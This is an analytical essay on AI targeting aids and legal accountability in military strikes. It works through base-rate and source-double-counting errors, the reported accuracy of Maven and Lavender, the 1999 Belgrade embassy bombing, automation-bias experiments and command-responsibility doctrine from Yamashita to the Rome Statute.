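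The cause is the small share of military buildings in the town. If half the buildings had been military, the tool would have flagged 500 and been right about 450 of them, or 90 percent. A supplier that tests its tool on equal numbers of barracks and houses can therefore honestly report 90 percent. To calculate the 32 percent, somebody has to combine the supplier's test results with an estimate of how many buildings in the town are military, which is more likely to come from the intelligence staff. The officer looking at the screen may have neither the test results nor the estimate.

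A 32 percent chance would fail most of the standards in the table, including Haque's. It might pass Corn's standard for civilian-type objects, "probable cause," which he borrowed from American law on police searches. Courts applying that law do not require the suspicion to be more likely right than wrong. But mistakenly bombing a house does much more harm than mistakenly searching it, which is a reason to want a higher standard for strikes.

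The example fits a tool that searches a whole town, but it fits Minab less well because planners there started from a list that people had compiled over decades, and most buildings on it were presumably military.

A single accuracy figure can also hide a dangerous kind of error. In Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines an autonomous drone that correctly identifies armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In an area with ten armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, it would classify about ten of each as armoured vehicles. Trumbull suggests flying it at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it 500 feet from schools. Both are good ideas, but the second requires an accurate list of schools.

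### Three sources, or one source three times

Evidence is easier to combine using odds. Suppose a building is equally likely to be military or civilian, so the odds are 1 to 1. A source then reports that it is military. If the source is nine times as likely to report this about a military building as about a civilian one, the report multiplies the odds by nine. The odds that the building is military are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent.

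If three such sources make their mistakes independently, their combined odds are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. That is a probability of 99.9 percent, which few people would call doubtful. But if the second and third sources merely copied the first, they would have repeated "military" whether or not it was true, so the probability is still 90 percent.

Software that merges many data sources cannot tell agreement between sources from repetition of one source unless it tracks where each fact originally came from. An old record may appear as a database entry, a label on a map and a line in a target folder. The building's absence from the no-strike list may then look like a fourth confirmation, even though the American target and no-strike lists draw on the same database. Human staff make the same mistake, but they can ask a colleague where he got his information.

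Suppose an analyst in another office has written a note that favours "civilian" by 20 to 1. Combined with the single source, the note changes the odds that the building is military to 9 to 20, so the probability falls from 90 to 31 percent. If nobody forwards the note, the screen still shows 90 percent, which is a fair summary of what the program received even though the building is probably civilian.

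The note's effect depends on its content. A remark that someone had built new walls might favour "civilian" by only 3 to 1, which would leave a 75 percent chance that the building was military. It is unclear what kind of remark the Minab analyst left, but Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* cites defence officials who said the government had intelligence about the site's conversion into a school, and that it never reached the planners. Information that specific could easily favour "civilian" by more than 20 to 1.

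Even if someone delivers such a note, double counting can leave it with little effect. A program that treats three copies of the old record as three independent sources starts with odds of 729 to 1 that the building is military. Adding the note lowers the odds to 729 to 20, or about 97 percent, whereas counting the record once would give the correct figure of 31 percent. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database might therefore have achieved little if the software had already counted the old label several times.

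A score can also leave out the age of a record. If 2 percent of the military buildings in a database pass into civilian use each year, only about 82 percent are still military after ten years. A program that has learned how reliable new records are would still score the ten-year-old ones as nearly certain.

A display could show the date of the newest evidence, the number of independent sources supporting a label and the databases that the program did not search. An officer could do more with these facts than with a more precise percentage. The officer would learn from them that some places had not been checked, though not what an unseen note contained.

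### A small error rate over 1,000 strikes

If 99 percent of the targets on a list are what the force believes they are, 1,000 strikes will include about ten mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes is roughly 1 in 23,000. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) makes the general point that even a low margin of error endangers thousands of civilians when software produces targets at an unprecedented rate.

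A more accurate process can therefore make more mistakes in total if it prepares more strikes. A slower staff that is right 97 percent of the time makes about nine mistakes in 300 strikes. Whether the faster campaign is worse depends on what its extra 700 strikes achieve and on whom the mistakes hit, since striking an empty shed and striking a full school each count as one error.

The law mostly judges strikes one at a time, so it can overlook the mistakes to be expected across many strikes. An officer who approves a single target with a 99 percent chance of being right would satisfy almost every standard in the table, and so would each colleague who does the same. But whoever decides to strike 1,000 such targets in a day can expect about ten mistakes, without knowing where they will fall. That person is also the one who can order the least certain targets checked again.

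### Reported error rates

Real figures are scarce, and they measure different things. The Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60 percent, but below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, Military Times reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a similar figure for the first generation of models in new terrain, with rates sometimes below 10 percent. All these figures predate the Iran war by well over a year, and the models have probably improved.

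The accuracy figures also do not show what share of Maven's strike recommendations were wrong. A program that misses half the tanks in a forest has poor accuracy but may rarely mistake a tractor for a tank. The human analysts in the same data were 84 percent accurate, so they still got about one object in six wrong.

An experimental Air Force targeting tool produced misleading confidence scores. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that the tool had been right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. He blamed its training data. Anyone who treated the score as a probability would have expected the tool to be wrong one time in ten, when it was wrong about three times in four.

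Correctly detecting an object does not settle whether it is a lawful target. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection did not show who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, a farm worker named Barakat later told American radio that he was on his way home with two friends when the attack killed them both and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

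The best-known error rate is for Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked people as suspected fighters. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists, which at one point included as many as 37,000 people.

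If the account is right, this 90 percent directly estimates the share of the system's selections that were correct, because the army sampled people whom the system had already selected. Unlike the figure in the example of the town, it does not need adjusting for the small share of fighters in the population. But if it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no such affiliation. One of the magazine's sources said that the number depended on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. A sample tested with one bar gives little information about a list drawn up with a lower one. Affiliation with Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

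The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either account without the sample, the definitions the checkers used and records of what the analysts did. Even a database could mislead analysts, because cross-referencing can make one mistaken report look like several confirmations.

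Airwars tried to measure results instead of accuracy. Its November 2026 study compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven arrived there. Bot Mutiny gives the figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

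Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for the other 19 or so. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, so chance could easily explain a difference of this size between the two periods.

Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had also declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, loosened a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could account for the whole increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that drawing significant conclusions about its role is "nigh impossible".

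The casualty counts are disputed. According to a critique in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars' 2023 data may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States because its criteria are broad. The American command for Africa, by contrast, seems to undercount. It accepts only six civilian deaths over years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, a summary of an investigation by The Guardian.

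The study is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused more harm per strike. It is stronger evidence against the confident claim that such tools have already made strikes safer for civilians, because Shabibi found no sign of that in Somalia. Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Pentagon knows which strikes used Maven, so it could test that claim by comparing them with similar strikes that did not.

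## When it is reasonable to rely on other people and on machines

An officer who approves a strike has seldom seen the target or measured the software's error rate himself, so he relies on other people for both. The law has to allow this, because an officer who repeated every check would approve very few strikes and would do most of the checks worse than the specialists. But he can also rely on others in a way that leaves a target unverified, and he may not notice that it is.

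### The argument for relying on someone else

Suppose an intelligence office tells a commander that a building is a barracks, and he approves a strike without checking for himself. The argument that he acted reasonably has four premises:

1. The office is competent at this kind of work.
2. Its task includes the check that he is leaving to it.
3. Nothing gives him a reason to doubt it on this occasion.
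4. Someone in fact does the check.

If all of these are true, somebody better placed than the commander has already checked the building, and checking it again would add little. If the office skipped the check without telling him, he may still have acted reasonably, because he had good reason to believe it had done the check. The state cannot use that defence so easily, because the office is also part of the state.

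Each premise, including competence, is harder to establish for a machine than for a person. An analyst who has spent years studying Iraqi barracks will usually admit that he does not know Iran, but a program may give a building unlike anything in its training data the same kind of label and score that it gives a familiar one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors currently tend to be plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. Users therefore learn little from experience about where a tool stops being competent.

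It is also easy to misjudge what a tool checks. A commander can ask an analyst whether he checked an image's date, but users of software often infer what it checks from how thorough it looks. Some Central Command staff apparently did this when they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. An update can change what a tool checks without its users noticing.

Whether reliance is reasonable also depends on whether there is any reason for doubt. A colleague who is unsure may hesitate or add a caveat, so if he does neither, that is at least weak evidence that he has no doubts. But if a program never checks for old records, the lack of an alert is no evidence that the records are new. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and psychologists distinguish two forms of it. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission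 when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Staff who were reassured by the lack of an alert from Maven about the Minab record would have made an error of omission.

Finally, someone has to do the check. Software performs a check only if a developer built it, someone switched it on and the necessary data are available. Human approval afterwards does not necessarily make up for a missing check, because an officer may approve a recommendation out of trust in the software without doing the check himself. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

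Machines have advantages as sources. A program can run the same check on every target without getting tired. A force can also test it on thousands of past cases before anyone relies on it, and so learn more about its error rate than most commanders know about a new analyst's.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In March 1999, early in NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American intelligence officers proposed bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. They knew its street address, but the military needed coordinates. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA director's testimony to Congress, describes how the officers got the wrong coordinates.

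An intelligence officer worked from three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997. None showed the headquarters or the Chinese embassy's current location. The officer estimated the headquarters' position with intersection and resection, techniques that soldiers learn for navigating on land by taking directions to and from known points. These techniques give only an approximate location and are unsuitable for aiming bombs. The building the officer chose was the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

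CIA staff reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The package sent to the military contained no caution about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and on the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They looked for embassies, hospitals and similar places nearby, but every database that listed the Chinese embassy still gave the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. Reviewers also compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this a "circular process" because it could not expose the original error.

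American officials had visited the new embassy several times, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the right address. But nobody had entered that address in the databases or consulted the people who knew it. Satellite images showed no flags or seals on the building.

One officer, whose job did not include targeting, came close to preventing the strike. He heard of the proposal by chance and remembered reading that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his doubt, but he left for training without passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's target list. He called Naples again, reached someone else and heard that the aircraft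 was already on its way. The people in Europe say they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the agency and was a legitimate target.

The bombs killed three Chinese journalists. *Shared Victimhood*, an article on Chinese newspaper coverage of the war, puts the number of injured at more than 20 and notes that China disputed the American conclusion that the bombing was an accident.

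The best defence of the people who approved the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target is that the process they trusted had a good record. Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, testified as deputy secretary of defense that NATO had attacked more than 900 targets and that this was the only one staff had matched to the wrong building during target development. Approvers did not normally question how analysts had located a target, but Hamre thought they would have done so here if the target folder had stated the method.

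But that record came from the usual process, and the CIA had assembled this target package by itself, which it did not normally do. It had no guidelines for doing so, and Tenet called it "precedent-setting". The approvers trusted an untried process as though it had the record of the usual one. A military force makes the same mistake if it trusts a tool to recommend buildings because the tool has proved good at finding vehicles.

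### Whether fault can vanish between agencies

A committee reviewed NATO's campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, the ICTY. It found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object but recommended no investigation. In its view, the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

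This is clearly right about the aircrew, who had no practical way to find out which organisation occupied an office building. It is less clearly right about the leaders, because they could have asked how anyone knew where the headquarters was, and they were responsible for the system of review. The committee's own standard requires commanders to set up effective intelligence gathering, but the committee did not apply it when discussing the embassy.

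One objection is that nobody in either agency can then be held at fault. The leaders are innocent because the CIA misinformed them. The CIA's officers did not order the attack, and they could say that military reviewers were supposed to catch mistakes. If both excuses succeed, a government can protect everyone from prosecution by having one agency find the targets and another approve them. The boundary between agencies also seems arbitrary, because the leaders would have had the same reasons to trust or doubt the location if the officer with the maps had worked for them.

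Part of the answer is that the committee was considering only criminal charges. The United States agreed to pay $28 million to the Chinese government and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and The Independent reported that Tenet commended the junior officer who had raised doubts. The penalties that the committee lists all fell on the CIA, which had supplied the wrong location. The committee mentions none for the military reviewers, although Hamre had told Congress that the bombing was ultimately the Pentagon's error.

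The committee's opinion also carries less authority than it may appear to. The members worked mainly from public documents, tended to assume that NATO's explanations were honest, and did not speak to anyone who had directed or carried out the bombing. They therefore judged the leaders' reliance on the CIA largely from what the American government had said about it.

AI has revived the argument over accountability for honest mistakes in war. Kevin Jon Heller has argued that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the existing one, since human soldiers who make honest mistakes also commit no crime. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable. She thinks targeting errors will increasingly come from linked human and machine faults,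 so accountability has to cover the whole system of people and software.

The Belgrade bombing gives both Heller and Bo some support. Heller is right that people could lose track of who was at fault even when no AI was involved. But looking at each person separately, which Bo warns against, made it easier to overlook how their errors combined. Bo's proposal does not settle which people should answer for a system's errors. A modest rule for reliance would help. Anyone who leaves a check to another person or a tool should be able to name that person or tool and explain why the choice was sensible. The approvers in 1999 could have named the CIA, but they would have had trouble explaining why they trusted its method of locating buildings.

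### Circular reliance

Reliance becomes circular when two parties each leave the same check to the other. For example, reviewers approve a recommendation quickly because they think the software has already removed the bad targets. The software company leaves some errors in because it expects the reviewers to catch them. Both can be sincere, and each may have a document that supports its assumption, such as a contract that makes the customer responsible for verifying the data or a staff procedure that assigns target screening to the software.

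Circular reliance makes people believe in a check that never took place, which is a different problem from counting one old record as several sources. Both happened at Belgrade, where the database comparison used the same faulty location twice and each later reviewer assumed that someone earlier had established where the building was. Tenet said the first mistake "took on the mantle of fact".

Circular reliance can remove much of the protection that several reviewers provide, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three reviewers would each catch 80 percent of bad targets if they looked properly. If all three look properly and make their mistakes independently, fewer than one bad target in 100 gets through. Suppose instead that each trusts the other two and looks properly at only one target in ten. Each then catches 8 percent of the bad targets, and about 78 percent get through.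 A single reviewer who looked properly at every target would let through 20 percent.

A new tool can have the same effect. It makes targeting safer only if it catches more errors than people miss by checking less carefully. Most targets on a good list are correct, so a reviewer rarely finds a mistake and cannot easily tell whether colleagues are still checking. A force could test this by putting a few known errors into target folders during exercises and seeing who objects.

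Hamre suggested that target folders describe how analysts located the target. The same idea works for AI. If a folder listed each check, who or what performed it, and the evidence used, a missing check would show up as a blank line. Filling in the folder would take staff time, so a force might reserve the full version for buildings where a mistake could kill many people.

### What experiments show

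The evidence that people become less careful when a machine advises them is more mixed than the term "automation bias" suggests. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

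After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The figure was 25 percent for people who knew somewhat more and 16 percent for those who knew the most. This pattern fits the theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge makes them cautious, though a range of nine percentage points is not large.

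Changing an answer does not necessarily show bias, because some of the advice was right. Participants got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds correct, compared with about half by guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to follow an adviser, and an officer who cannot interpret a satellite image is in a similar position.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

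| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Agreed that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagreed | +27 points | −7 points |

The researchers conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately, perhaps because of their training. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, which gave them less reason to change their answers. This greater skill probably explains only one or two points of the nine-point gap, because in Horowitz and Kahn's data each extra practice round that a participant got right lowered the chance of switching after AI advice by about one percentage point. Other differences are harder to rule out as explanations. The cadets took part three years later, after chatbots had become common, and far more of them were men and students of science or engineering.

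The null results are at least as relevant to the law. Cadets followed AI advice about as often as human advice, and the small difference was not statistically significant. In the matched public sample, neither the type of adviser nor the testing it was said to have undergone made a significant difference. These results suggest that much of what people call automation bias may be a readiness to accept advice from any source, as the reviewers did in 1999.

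The description of the adviser's testing did influence the cadets. In this comparison, where the published switching rates are lower overall, they changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, which it probably would be in real life. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Officers might also respond to a supplier's claims about testing that have no bearing on the accuracy of the advice, so it is important that somebody else has confirmed those claims.

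The clearest measure of bias comes from the easier rounds, in which participants had enough visual information to check the advice. When AI advice contradicted their first answer, members of the public switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 9 percent of trials. That rate would be high for a final check before 1,000 strikes if many of the recommendations were wrong.

Neither experiment tested serving targeting officers. Both measured how people respond to advice rather than whether they notice a missing warning, and failing to notice one is closer to what may have happened at Minab. Research outside the military suggests that good tools may make such failures more likely. Users get little practice at catching errors when a tool is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation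 was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 2003 people trusted a machine too much, and failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

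Some mistakes that look like automation bias may have another cause. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge Lavender's recommendations were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better training for operators would not have helped much, because they were applying the standard their superiors had set.

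### When relying on a strike recommendation is reasonable

An officer can reasonably rely on a recommendation from an AI targeting aid if he has good grounds to believe that:

1. someone other than the supplier has tested the tool on this kind of target, with data as old and incomplete as the data now in use, and it did well enough for the harm at stake;
2. he knows which checks the tool makes and which it does not;
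3. he can see the dates and sources behind the recommendation, and nobody has raised a doubt about the target that remains unresolved;
4. a named person has done each necessary check that the tool omits, using evidence independent of the recommendation.

He does not need to establish all this himself. A testing office can report on the tool, and a targeting officer can record who made which checks. But he is then relying on their word, and they may be relying on someone else's. The chain has to end with an observation of the target recent enough to show what the building is now. At Minab, the imagery in use was seven years old, and later approvals could not make up for that.

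The conditions should be less demanding when there is no time to meet them. At the 1999 hearing, Representative Julian Dixon distinguished a pilot who makes a split-second mistake under fire from staff who misidentify a building over weeks of planning. He said that the pilot's case deserves compassion, while the staff's "demands that we do better". A crew defending a ship against an incoming missile may have to act on a tool's output with no independent check, which is reasonable provided that someone tested the tool properly beforehand.

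Relying on a warning should also require less evidence than relying on a recommendation to attack. If a mediocre tool flags a supposed barracks as a possible school, its output probably proves nothing, but it is a good reason to pause and check, because a pause usually does much less harm than a mistaken strike. If the same tool classified a building as military, its output would be far too weak to justify bombing it. The same standard applies to warnings from people. The officer who telephoned Naples could not prove that the building was the wrong one, and he should not have needed proof to get the strike held while someone checked.

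## What commanders should have known

Someone who relies too readily on a colleague or a program usually fails to learn a fact he could have found out. Under a should-have-known standard, he is responsible for what he would have known if he had done his duty. Lawyers use "should have known" for two purposes, and people discussing Minab sometimes confuse them.

"Should have known" can be a test of care. If an officer approves a strike on a clinic that an old file lists as a barracks, and does not check the file's date, he should have known what the building was because he could feasibly have found out. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement issued twelve days after the Minab strike, used the phrase in roughly this sense when it urged investigators to consider what those responsible should have known about the school. Failing this test is not by itself a war crime. The UN investigators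 applied a similar test in September. According to the Los Angeles Times, they found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

The phrase "should have known" is also used in the law of command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Suppose that pilots bomb the clinic knowing what it is. Their general didn't order the attack, but he had received reports that they had bombed clinics before and had done nothing about it. He may be guilty because he should have known what his pilots would do. This test concerns what he should have known about his subordinates' crimes, rather than about how a building was being used.

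### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until the surrender, while his troops murdered civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. The American military commission that tried him and sentenced him to death thought it "absurd" to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder. But it held that a commander could be criminally liable if such crimes were widespread and he made no effective attempt to discover and control them.

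The United Nations War Crimes Commission later saw two possible grounds for the verdict. Either the crimes were so widespread that he must have known, or he had failed in a duty to find out how his troops behaved. A commander who had heard nothing of the crimes would be guilty only on the second ground.

The Hostages tribunal acquitted Rendulic over the burning of Finnmark but was stricter with Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who had commanded German forces in the Balkans. It held that a commander of occupied territory neglected his duty if he did not obtain complete information, and it would not accept failure to read reports as an excuse. Reports of the killings had reached List's headquarters.

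| Standard | Operative words | Must a superior seek information? |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita, 1945 | "no effective attempt by a commander to discover and control the criminal acts" | Apparently, at least once crimes are widespread |
| Hostages judgment, 1948 | "fails to require and obtain complete information" | Yes, though List had received reports |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2), 1977 | "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" | Only once he has information pointing to crimes |
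| Čelebići appeal, 2001 | "had reason to know" | Only once he has information pointing to crimes |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, military commanders | "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | Probably |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, civilian superiors | "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" | No |

The conference that adopted Additional Protocol I rejected a broad "should have known" test. In 2001 the appeal judges of the ICTY had to decide how much of that test still applied. The case concerned the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, where guards had killed and abused detainees. Prosecutors argued that a superior who lacks information about crimes still has "reason to know" of them if he lacks it because he seriously neglected his duty to get it.

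The judges disagreed. They reviewed the trials held after the Second World War and concluded that the courts that spoke of a duty to know had also found that something put the accused on notice. One court, for example, said the German industrialist Hermann Roechling had a duty to keep himself informed about the forced labourers in his works, but it also noted that he could not have missed their prisoners' uniforms during his inspections.

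Under the Čelebići rule a commander need not go looking for crimes, but he has to inquire once he has a reason to. The reason can be quite general. It may be enough that he has heard that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. He need not have read the information if it was available to him, and judges may presume that he knew if he had the means to find out and deliberately refrained. The UN tribunal for Rwanda followed the same rule in 2002, in the case of Ignace Bagilishema, which IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard* quotes. (The IRMCT is the body that took over the remaining work of both tribunals.)

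The rule does not cover a commander who heard nothing because he never set up a reporting system. The ICTY judges thought this failure might be a matter for military discipline but was not necessarily a crime. They feared that a wider rule would come close to convicting people for negligence, which is a fair worry when the charge is murder or torture. But the narrower rule leaves a commander who builds a poor reporting system with less to fear from a prosecutor than one who builds a good system and ignores its reports.

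Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, may close this gap for military commanders. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, interpret its "should have known" as a negligence standard with a duty to seek out reasonably available information, which is the natural meaning of the words. However, a civilian superior who merely failed to ask is not liable, because the prosecutor must show that he knew or "consciously disregarded" clear information, according to the text reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, an online library of international criminal law.

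Just Security's analysis of Minab applies the civilian test to military commanders, describing Article 28 as requiring that a commander either knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. This makes Article 28 look harder to use against officers than it is. The civilian test would matter for someone like a defence secretary, unless a court decided that he was effectively acting as a military commander. Just Security's conclusion that Article 28 is unlikely to apply to Minab on the known facts is probably still correct, but mainly because nobody has identified a crime by a subordinate.

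### A machine is not a subordinate

Command responsibility requires a superior to have effective control over the people who commit the crimes, meaning a real ability to prevent and punish those crimes, regardless of the superior's formal position. IRMCT's *Superior responsibility* quotes a 2008 appeal judgment that calls effective control the ultimate standard. In the Čelebići case, Zdravko Mucić argued that no document had ever appointed him commander. The judges upheld the finding that he was one because he controlled the guards, arranged transfers of detainees and had the authority to release them.

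The doctrine of command responsibility does not fit an AI targeting aid. A commander can switch the aid off, which is a kind of prevention, but he cannot punish it. The doctrine also assumes that the subordinate is individually guilty, and a program cannot be guilty.

Not everyone who works around the program is clearly the commander's subordinate. Central Command's targeting officers clearly answered to its commander. The DIA staff who kept the Minab record worked for another agency, so he could complain about them but probably could not discipline them. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir employs several former senior officers to keep Maven running, some with security clearances at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. The command could presumably have asked Palantir to replace one of them, but any customer can do that. The Čelebići judgment warns against convicting a superior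 when the link of control is "absent or too remote". When information is divided, the person who has the missing fact is often outside the chain of command of the person who needs it.

### An honest mistake may leave no crime to answer for

Suppose a general knows that his staff approve strike recommendations almost without looking, and one of the targets turns out to be a clinic. If everyone on the staff sincerely believed it was a barracks, none of them intentionally attacked civilians. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, the general then has no subordinate's crime to answer for, even though he knew about the sloppy work. An arrangement that keeps the staff ignorant can therefore protect both them and their superior.

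The result would be different if one targeting officer had recognised the clinic and said nothing. It might also be different if at least one subordinate was reckless and the court treats reckless attacks as war crimes. No public information about Minab suggests that anyone in the chain of approval recognised the school.

Command responsibility is an odd charge against a commander who approved the strike himself, because the doctrine covers superiors who failed to act while their subordinates committed crimes. A commander who puts a building on the strike list has acted, so a prosecutor would ask whether he did so with intent or recklessness.

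A superior can also be liable for failing to punish a crime after it happens. Cohen's sources said that Pentagon leaders did not order the usual full intelligence review of the Minab strike partly because they remembered one from the year before. That review had undermined President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the head of the DIA later lost his job. Under the Čelebići rule, judges may treat a deliberate refusal to find out as knowledge. But a separate investigation was under way, so it is hard to say that Central Command refused to find out. In any case, a superior has this duty to punish only if a crime was committed.

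### Whether error rates and warnings count as notice

To be on notice for command responsibility, a superior needs information suggesting that his subordinates may commit crimes. Under the test of care, he needs only information suggesting that a target requires checking. The same document can easily be enough under the test of care but fall far short of what command responsibility requires.

Scharf and Bazzy stress that the Israeli army reportedly used Lavender widely although it knew that about one selection in ten was wrong. That figure is good notice to a commander under the test of care, but it is weak evidence that his subordinates will commit crimes, since every method of finding targets has some error rate. In judgments collected by the Case Matrix Network, international judges have required information "sufficiently alarming" to justify further inquiry, and have distinguished it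 from knowledge of the general situation. Knowing an average error rate seems closer to knowing the general situation.

A report that analysts using the software spend 20 seconds on each person and check only whether he is male describes the conduct of subordinates, much as a report of drinking before a mission does. If approving attacks in that way can be a crime, such a report would give their commander reason to inquire. He would learn more about that risk from information about how analysts use the software than from a more precise measure of its accuracy.

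The warnings about old Iranian data are more specific than an error rate. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's report that much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old, including data on the Guard's site beside the school. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached every fixed site.

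According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, the CNN report said that guidance in the system required a senior officer's approval before staff could add a site to the strike list. This could be important to investigators because, if it is right, the warnings probably concerned particular sites and not just the Iranian records in general. There should also be a record of who gave the approvals, though one officer may have approved hundreds of sites together.

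Under the test of care, a warning to re-verify a record is about as clear a notice as commanders can get. Commanders could justify the order in which analysts worked by saying it made sense to check missile launchers first, but this does not explain why they struck sites the analysts had not reached. The law professor Adil Haque called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable", as Common Dreams reports in *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. That may be too strong for some targets, on which commanders could have had newer evidence, but no such evidence has emerged for the school building.

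The warnings do little to help a prosecutor prove command responsibility, because an old record suggests a mistake rather than a subordinate's crime. The analyst's 2019 remarks help even less, since they apparently never became available to the commanders. But under the Čelebići rule, an officer who clicked past an alert without reading it had the information it contained.

### Software as a "digital subordinate"

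Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt command responsibility by treating AI targeting aids as "digital subordinates" of the people who control them. War crimes normally require intent or knowledge, but a commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes that he didn't know about but should have. If software counts as a subordinate, they argue, courts could apply this lower standard to people who rely on it carelessly.

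Scharf and Bazzy apply three of a commander's duties toward troops to AI systems. The duty to train becomes a duty to design and test the system so that it complies with the law, and to correct it when it errs. The duty to intervene becomes a duty to monitor the system and be able to stop it. Discipline falls on the humans behind the software, because software cannot experience punishment. Developers, procurement officers and operators would owe these duties alongside field commanders, since in Scharf and Bazzy's view each of them commands one layer of the system.

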